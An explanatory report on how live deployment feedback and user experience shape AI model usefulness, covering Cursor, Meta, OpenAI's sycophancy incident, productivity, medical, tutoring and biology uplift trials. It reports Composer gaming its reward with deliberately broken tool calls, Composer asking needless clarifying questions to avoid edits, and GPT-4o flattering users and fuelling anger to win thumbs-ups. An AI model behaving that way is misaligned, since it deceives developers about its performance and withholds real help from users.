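Simulation still has advantages, because a developer can repeat a task thousands of times, check every result with tests and let the agent fail without annoying users. Jackson and colleagues say simulation has worked very well for coding, and they use live training to supplement it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of a leading model's ability comes from each.

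### What Cursor gained, and what its models exploited

With live training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed for the same amount of coding. If users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, rejections would have fallen by about 30%. Tab therefore seems to have improved mostly by learning when to show nothing. An ordinary benchmark that requires a completion every time would not measure this improvement.

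Cursor compared versions of its coding model, Composer, by assigning users to different ones. With training on live use, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Replies also came 10.3% faster, which may partly explain the drop in complaints.

Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error. Each gain comes from one stage of a process that Cursor repeats, so the total improvement could be large. But multiplying 2.28% by the number of updates could overstate it, because later stages may yield less.

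Both models learn whatever the reward favours, including behaviour that Cursor didn't want, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made a broken tool call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask unnecessary questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking the user to clarify the request. The share of replies containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live training than in simulation because real users complain when an agent doesn't do its job, but users can only complain about failures they notice.

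### Meta's fifteen versions

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight afterwards. For each deployed version, Meta sampled recent conversations and had annotators compare alternative replies. It used these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the reply an annotator would prefer, and then trained the chat model to write replies that the reward model scored highly.

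Nie and colleagues tested each new version for a week by randomly assigning users to it or to the current one. They measured the breadth of engagement, which is the average share of periods in the week when a user was active, and its depth, which is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Seven of the eight deployed versions raised both. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

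Some of this came from new features. Letting the characters draw pictures on request, for example, raised breadth by 1.7%. Another randomised test is better evidence about the feedback loop itself. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier ones. The copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth, so live users were still valuable to a developer that already had many old conversations.

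The main reward came from annotators' comparisons, and users' own feedback played a smaller part. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but they used these predictions only to help select training examples, because a chat model could exploit them too easily. Live use mainly gave Meta realistic conversations for annotators to judge.

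The model did this job well without matching its rivals on benchmarks. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, the seventh version scored lower than the Llama model it came from on all eight standard tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for Llama and 76.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Yet when annotators compared it with GPT-4o in social chat, it won 46.2% of the time, up from 37.4% for the third version. A buyer who compared the two on mathematics would have expected a much wider gap. The seventh version preceded the launch, so its progress came from feedback by annotators and internal testers. That progress is evidence for the value of feedback on the actual job, but it does not show what millions of users add.

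### How version 12 failed

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and is most reliable for replies like the ones it was trained on. The chat model is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes too far, the chat model produces replies that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

This happened with Meta's version 12. On conversations from user traffic, the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for the versions that succeeded. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta tried the new version on users, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. Meta now tries to keep the reward model's preference rate below 65% and treats a wide gap between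 the rates for the two kinds of conversation as a warning.

Success meant only that a version raised engagement, which is not the same as being useful. An engineer whose agent repairs the login page at the first attempt may send one message, while one whose agent keeps failing may send twenty and come back the next day. The second agent would do better on both of Meta's measures. Engagement may be an acceptable measure for entertainment, where people use the product for its own sake, although even there it doesn't prove that they benefit. Cursor's count of lasting edits is closer to measuring usefulness, but an edit can also last because nobody has noticed its faults.

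### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Thumbs-ups can mislead developers, even though they look like a more direct sign of a good answer. Nie and colleagues found that users often give one at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to flatter. Users also tend to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so training on their reactions discourages questions, the opposite of the problem with Composer.

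An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing to all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025, made the model praise users excessively, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

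The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, so it was poorly suited to showing that those reactions were misleading. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results with users, and later said this was the wrong call.

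OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days after the release before it saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". User feedback had helped cause the problem that feedback from many more users then helped OpenAI find. A developer with few users might have taken longer to find it.

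### When users cannot judge the result

Poor feedback can also make a model worse over time. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) ran small models through simulated working days and trained them each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In an online shop with simulated customers, models that learned only from attempts with a truly good outcome rose from 13 points out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work improved for a few days and then lost most of their gains.

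Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that read the customers' reactions. One version counted polite remarks such as "thanks for trying" as approval. Three of its five runs collapsed after the model learned from one to three of these misjudged failures on the first night. A more careful version ignored unclear reactions, and four of its five runs stayed close to the best result for two weeks. Those four then declined to between 9 and 22 points by day 60. Few of their lessons were wrong, and Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined.

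Reading feedback carefully doesn't help if the user is mistaken. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had really changed their booking. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the attempts the model learned from were failures. After this training, the larger of the two models completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Even with perfectly accurate feedback, it fell to 13%, perhaps because most of what it learned came from one kind of task.

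The engineer with the login page could make the same mistake and thank the agent for a fix that leaves the security hole open. The error might later show up in the server's log, but the model's developer may never see that log. A developer that combines users' reactions with later outcomes therefore has better training data than one that has only the reactions.

Kongsilp's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and a single bad lesson could make up most of a night's training. Cursor and Meta average over far more reactions, so a few misplaced thank-yous would do less harm. But averaging doesn't correct an error that most users share, as the GPT-4o update showed.

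### What users know that a model does not

User feedback would be of little use if models could find their own mistakes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether models can do this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using 1,000 examples from real conversations in which a user had objected to a reply. They asked a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to improve each reply, once with the user's objection and once without. The table gives the share of new replies that resolved the issue.

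| Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The small model gained more from feedback, but it still did worse with feedback than the large model did without it. Giving feedback to both models narrowed the gap from 44 points to 36. Giving it only to the large model would have widened the gap to 63 points.

These percentages are uncertain because another model graded the replies. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked a sample of the grades by hand, agreement on the real conversations was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grading also favours a model that has read the objection, because replies were graded on whether they dealt with it.

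A second experiment, in which the researchers planted errors in good answers, is more reliable, with agreement of 0.81. Feedback raised the large model's success from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%. In a smaller test, telling a model only that its answer was wrong, as a thumbs-down does, gave about a third of the benefit of telling it how to fix the answer.

Both experiments measure how well a model revises one answer when given the user's comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they didn't test this. Training also requires separating faults from personal taste. Only about 48% of the objections they extracted applied to everyone who might ask the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found an error in the first recipe.

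An automated judge often failed to pick the improved reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real cases where only the reply written with feedback resolved the issue, and had a stronger model choose the better of the two replies. It chose the one written with feedback in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. These figures are uncertain too, because agreement on real conversations was weak, but even with the planted errors the judge was right in only 55% of the large model's cases. It tended to favour stylistic changes. Many benchmarks for open-ended work rely on such judges, so two models could score the same even though one fixes more of the problems users care about.

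### Do more users keep helping?

A follower needs only a modest product to catch up if the leading developer learned nearly everything it could from its first hundred thousand users, but the advantage is much harder to remove if the leader is still learning from its ten-millionth user.

Each additional observation reduces uncertainty by less than the one before, which helps a follower with less data. Suppose half of an agent's edits last and a new version raises the share by Cursor's 2.28%, to 51.1%. A developer would need about 30,000 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A product with 1,000 edits a day would take two months to collect them, and one with a million would take less than two hours. Both developers can eventually learn that the new version is better, but the one with the larger product can test many more ideas in a year.

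Economists have studied the value of user feedback to search engines, which have relied on it for longer than chatbots have. Liu, McAfee and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, point out that even if more data improves results, any viable newcomer might easily collect enough to get most of the benefit. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, tested the effect of data with Cliqz, a small German search engine, which kept its algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of user data it could use. More data hardly improved results for popular searches but substantially improved results for rare ones.

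The search engine Cliqz gave results about as good as Google's for popular searches but much worse for rare ones, which made up 74% of the traffic in the study. More data on a single query can therefore quickly become less useful while the larger company keeps an overall advantage. A benchmark of common queries would have shown the two search engines to be nearly equal.

The same may be true of AI models. If one conversation in 100,000 is about a particular accounting program, a product with ten million conversations a day will have 100 about it, and a product with 100,000 will have one. But a language model can apply what it learns from one accounting program to another, while Cliqz's data helped mainly with searches that people had made before. The advantage of scale is therefore probably smaller for language models, though nobody has run the equivalent of the Cliqz experiment on one.

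Two recent studies differ on whether the gains from additional training data taper off. In *SERM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance retrained a search-ranking model three times, two weeks apart, on examples from live searches. More than four-fifths of the improvement in the top result came in the first round. Other AI models labelled these examples, so the pattern may not hold for feedback from users alone. Dong and colleagues found that code completion kept improving as they added data, with no sign of levelling off. They studied one task over a limited range of data, though, and the gains could still level off beyond it.

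Feedback also goes out of date. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches to shoppers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Retraining it daily on live clicks raised the click-through rate in an online trial. Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices correctly 73% of the time for that month's batch but 57% for October's; guessing would have given 50%. A leader's old feedback therefore loses some of its value, which helps a follower, but the follower still needs its own live users to get new feedback.

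## Deployment experience: how people and organisations learn to use a model

User feedback helps developers change a model, but users also learn to work with a model that stays the same. After six months with a coding agent, an engineer knows which of its fixes to read line by line, and her company has probably changed its code reviews to catch the agent's usual mistakes. A rival model with the same benchmark scores might work less well for her at first because she doesn't yet know how it tends to fail.

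Medical trials show that people working with a model can get very different results than the model gets alone. Trials that show how much experience matters are much harder to find in any field.

### Three kinds of learning

Users learn what to ask for, what background to supply and when to doubt an answer. Organisations change the order of the steps in a job, who does each one and who checks it. Developers learn what goes wrong in practice and change the product to prevent it. At the company with the login page, the engineer might learn to tell the agent that some passwords contain accented letters. The company might have a colleague test every change to the login code, and the agent's developer might add a warning that appears whenever a repair affects passwords.

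To measure the effect of skill, researchers would give all users the same model in the same product, train a randomly chosen half of them and compare the results. Comparing heavy users with beginners isn't enough, because people who get good results from a tool are more likely to keep using it. To measure the effect of workflow, researchers would assign whole teams to the old routine or the new one, again with the same model. To measure the effect of the developer's knowledge, they would compare an early release of the product with the current one, using the same model in both.

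The developer's knowledge is built into the product, so a new customer benefits from it on the first day. Each user, however, needs time to become skilled with the product, and the user's company loses that skill when the user leaves.

### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of AI at work. METR ran it in early 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models.

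The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. After the study, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Inexperience could partly explain the slowdown. Almost all the programmers had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before, and Becker and colleagues gave them only basic training. Newman (2025) points out in *Not So Fast* that their results did not visibly improve as they gained experience during the study, which counts against this explanation. But each programmer did only about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, which gave them perhaps 15 hours of practice. Some may also have used AI too eagerly. They described their use as experimental on 119 tasks and as heavy as possible on 57, and AI slowed them down less on the 70 tasks where they used it normally.

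Newman puts more weight on the projects, which had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code. The programmers knew things about the code that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line kept an old version working. The AI didn't have this information, and the programmers accepted only 39% of the code Cursor generated.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and published these estimates the following February (METR, 2026).

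| Programmers | Period | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| ten of the original 16 | from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

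A study can miss much of AI's benefit if participants hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has 20 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, ten of them take 1.8 hours each and the other ten take half an hour each, so the total falls from 40 hours to 23, a saving of about 43%. If the programmer keeps eight of the half-hour tasks out of the study, the total for the remaining tasks falls from 24 hours to 19, and the measured saving is only about 21%.

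The programmers who took part in both trials seem to have gone from slower with AI to faster. They had more experience by then, but they also had newer models and could use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial can't separate these causes. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 25% for the programmer who gained the most. The 25% figure could reflect skill or easier tasks, and because it is the highest of 57 estimates, it may be partly luck.

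The most recent figures come from METR (2026), which surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. For the value of their work, which matters more to an employer, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, like building an interactive chart that their project doesn't really need.

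People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. This may be because skill matters, or because people who gain little stop using the tools. METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and in the early 2025 trial people had overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of only two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

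AI probably saves programmers more time now than it did in early 2025, but none of these studies shows how much of the change comes from practice.

### Medical advice for the public

Users may fail to reach the right answer even when the model can give it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of someone with a medical problem, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They then named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Others used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or their own knowledge.

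Given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than participants without a model.

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. So roughly 26 percentage points were lost because the models received an incomplete description or misread it, and about another 34 because participants didn't put the right suggestion in their answers. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's opening message left out important symptoms. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain,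 but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

On their own, GPT-4o chose the correct course of action in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%. When participants used the models, neither group differed significantly from the people who had no model, and about 43% of all answers were correct. GPT-4o's 16-point lead had more or less vanished. Two models with unequal scores can therefore be equally useful, or no use at all, when the user is the limiting factor. In that situation, a better model may help less than a product that prompts users for missing symptoms.

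Bean and colleagues found almost no correlation between the models' scores on medical exam questions and the participants' results on the same topics. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly related.

The trial shows how much people could still learn, but it doesn't measure learning, because each participant dealt with at most two cases and had little chance to improve. People with real symptoms might also describe them more fully than people who have just read about them, and newer models may generate better questions.

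### A clinic network that adapted to its tool

Learning over time is easier to see at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a health worker with three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2024 Penda gave its officers a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model commented on a patient's record when the officer pressed a button. Officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda's next version checked the record automatically as the officer filled it in. It showed green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one, and officers had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

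Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied this version from January to April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool then judged the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period of the study, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These figures imply treatment errors in about 49% of their visits, compared with about 57% for officers without it. Slightly fewer of their patients said they weren't feeling better eight days later (3.8% against 4.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

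The tool used GPT-4o throughout, so the study shows what people learned while the model stayed the same. The developers learned that an early design checked the record too late, when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Watching officers at work also showed that replies had become slow when many people used the tool at once. Penda rewrote the software so that replies took less than three seconds on average.

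Penda changed its routine as well. Some officers had been filling in records after the patient had gone to collect medicines, too late for advice to help, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. It appointed an experienced colleague at each clinic to help the others. It also told officers how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers, which surprised many of them. At the start, 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. The share later fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

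Officers also seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool could flag them. The share of visits in which the tool's opening check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but hardly changed in the other group. This is partly learning from the model rather than learning to use it, so officers might keep the benefit even if Penda switched the tool off.

Active coaching began after the first month. The table shows how many fewer errors officers with the tool made than officers without it, before and after that point.

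| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence for the value of coaching. The evidence is suggestive, but the 95% intervals for treatment errors overlap (−3.0 to 11.1% in the first month and 6.8 to 18.3% afterwards), and by a rough calculation the difference between the two periods is just short of statistical significance. Penda was also fixing the tool's speed and alert thresholds during the first month. Even if the improvement is real, it combines all three kinds of learning.

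OpenAI, which paid for the study and helped to analyse it, attributes the results to a capable model, a good fit with clinical work and the effort to win over staff. It adds that model performance is "no longer the limiting factor". The study can't show that, because Penda tried only one model. It does suggest that benchmarks can fail to measure things a clinic needs. Penda considered a quick reply more important than the extra accuracy of models that reason at length, because advice that came too late would not affect care.

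A later trial at the same clinics measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o, and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

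This time, nobody added incentives to use the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice to be mostly or completely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%, and the panel considered 72% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

The two studies measured different things, so their results don't show that the tool stopped working without the extra encouragement. Korom and colleagues counted errors in records, which are common, while Agweyu and colleagues counted failed treatments, which are rare and depend on much besides the officer. The studies agreed where their measures were similar, since experts in the later trial also gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the tool. Some officers in that trial's control group may also have used the tool during the earlier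 rollout, which had ended only four days before. Anything they learned from it would have reduced the difference between the groups.

### AI tutors in the classroom

Two randomised trials of AI tutors in schools found gains of different sizes. In Sierra Leone, Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested lessons in which teachers set the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that students could consult when they were stuck on exercises on the Khan Academy website.

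| Place | Students | Measure | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | mathematics test after eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | grades 6 to 8, behind in mathematics | district mathematics test, per school year | +0.06 to +0.08 |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

How students used the tutors may explain the difference. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the classes with Gemini used it for at least 12 hours, and only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer. In Tennessee, nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Khan Academy has since redesigned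 the product, three years after launch, so that the tutor starts by itself, after finding that students weren't asking for help.

But the students also differed, and that might be enough to explain the gap between the two trials. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The benefit rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in a student's starting level. A student who started one standard deviation below average would therefore have gained only about 0.06, close to the result in Tennessee, where all the students were in remedial classes. Nobody knows whether the pattern from Sierra Leone holds in Tennessee, but because it might, the comparison can prove little about ways of using a tutor.

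The comparison groups differed too. Many of the students without Khanmigo used other practice software. No group used Khan Academy without its tutor, so Oreopoulos and Low had to rely on earlier studies to conclude that the gains were similar to those from the website alone. In Sierra Leone, the comparison students had ordinary lessons, in a country short of qualified teachers.

Neither trial isolates the effect of experience. Google & Fab AI gave five to six hours of training to every teacher, including those who then taught without Gemini. This makes the comparison fairer, but the trial can't show how much the training helped. The model also changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. In Tennessee, the gains were larger in the second year, when students practised more. Schools may have got better at running the sessions, but more practice could raise scores whatever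 the tutor did.

Letting instructors decide how to use AI has also improved learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared classes where instructors had introduced their own uses of AI with classes where they hadn't. The gain was 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Most of the tests were supervised paper exams, on which students couldn't have used AI. Because the other classes had no such programme, the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the instructors' designs and how much from the AI.

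### Trials that keep the model fixed

A few experiments give everyone the same tool and change only how people use it. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) comes closest to testing skill. It reports an experiment in a compulsory statistics course at a Chilean university, where all students could use a study assistant that Gallegos had built in ChatGPT with material from ten earlier semesters. Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students received three messages encouraging them to try the assistant. Before the final exam, about half the students, chosen in a new random draw, received three emails on how to study with it. The emails suggested asking for step-by-step reasoning, included prompts for generating practice questions, and advised students to check the answers.

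Encouragement had no clear effect on midterm results. Guidance raised final exam results by 0.21 standard deviations and the chance of passing by 12 percentage points. Scores improved on questions that required written reasoning but did not detectably change on multiple-choice questions. Students who received the guidance were also more likely to say they had used the assistant as a tutor.

Gallegos concludes that learning depends less on adopting such a tool than on knowing how to use it. The result for guidance supports the claim that knowing how to use the tool matters, but it is imprecise. With 289 students, a simple comparison of groups has a standard error of about 0.12 standard deviations, so the true benefit could be anywhere from zero to about 0.4. The evidence that adoption doesn't help is much weaker, because encouragement raised the share of students using the assistant by only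 11 percentage points. Even if using it had improved a student's result by half a standard deviation, the encouraged group's average would have risen by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which the trial was far too small to detect.

Other experiments changed the rules for using a tutor. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that university students learned more when they could use an AI tutor from the start than when they had to read on their own first. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse in a later exam, while those with a version that gave only tutoring-style guidance did not. These results seem opposite, but the first experiment delayed access to the tutor and the second limited the help it gave. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026),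 in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, combined an AI tutor with a routine in which students practise until they get three answers in a row right. The routine alone didn't improve results on a later test. Results were better with the tutor built in, but the gains were only marginally significant.

Workflow can matter a great deal even in software without a language model. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, studied 83 Indian schools that all had Khan Academy and found that giving schools more help with running the sessions improved results.

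All these experiments concern ways of using one tool. To find out whether experience gives a leading model an advantage over a follower, researchers would also have to vary the model. Suppose a team new to AI completes 50 jobs a month with either of two equally capable models. After six months with the leader's model, it completes 65 a month with that model and 60 with the follower's. Experience adds 15 jobs a month, but ten of those carry over to the follower's model, so the leader's advantage is only five.

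No trial has measured that split for a language model, though researchers have tested each half of the design separately. *StudentBench* (2026) assigned students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, to tutors based on different models, without telling them which. Giving half the students in each group guidance like Gallegos's would show whether the same advice helps with every model.

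Much of what people learned in these studies would probably carry over to another model. Advice to ask for practice questions and check the answers applies to any capable chatbot. Penda's officers would still need to fill in records during the visit if the alerts came from another model, and Penda built AI Consult to make GPT-4o easy to replace. The alert thresholds are less certain to carry over, because Penda set them by writing examples into GPT-4o's instructions and watching what happened. With the same examples, another model might give too many red alerts, and officers might start ignoring them again.

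## Biology uplift trials: from test answers to laboratory work

Advice about a laboratory experiment is useful only to someone who can do the experiment. Much of that ability is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Language models already do very well on written biology questions. METR notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Governments and AI developers worry that such models could help untrained people misuse biology, so researchers have begun to test whether models with high scores also help people succeed in the laboratory.

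### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares what people achieve with and without an AI model. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and decide at random who gets the AI, which avoids self-selection. The control group usually keeps internet access, because people without a chatbot can still search for instructions or watch a video. So the trial measures what the model adds to the tools people already have.

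Researchers also choose the main outcome, called the primary endpoint, before they see any results. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report only the one that looked best. With 20 independent outcomes and the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference even if the AI has no effect. In a careful trial, graders don't know which group produced the work.

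Benchmarks grade a model's answers to complete questions, often written by experts. In a trial, researchers grade what a novice produces with the model's help. The novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it to the model, judge the reply and act on it. A failure at any of these stages can keep the novice from benefiting from good advice, as happened when members of the public used chatbots for medical problems.

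### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI's abilities in biology, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

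Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Staff gave them a goal for each task but no instructions. Three core tasks together represented the work of building a virus, and used one that is relatively safe to handle. The primary endpoint was success at all three.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
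|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Only nine people completed the core workflow, four with AI and five without. A one-sided test, which tested only for a benefit from AI, gave *P* = 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

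After the study, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for producing the virus. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the mark to favour either one.

The AI group had more successes in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest (*P* = 0.059), and AI users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates for growing cells was significant, at 80% with AI and 63% without. But people decided whether to keep coming, so those who remained in the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

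Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because someone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones, so an early lead tends to last. A statistical model of how far each person got gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI provided any benefit, however small.

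Another statistical model, which combined the results of all the tasks, estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this sort by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint would have had if more people had finished.

### How much nine completions can show

With two more completions, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% against 6.6%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

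The researchers had planned for about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because only 6.6% of the control group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

The lack of a significant difference is compatible with no effect, a moderate benefit or a moderate harm, but it is strong evidence against a very large benefit. If AI had raised the completion rate to 40%, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four.

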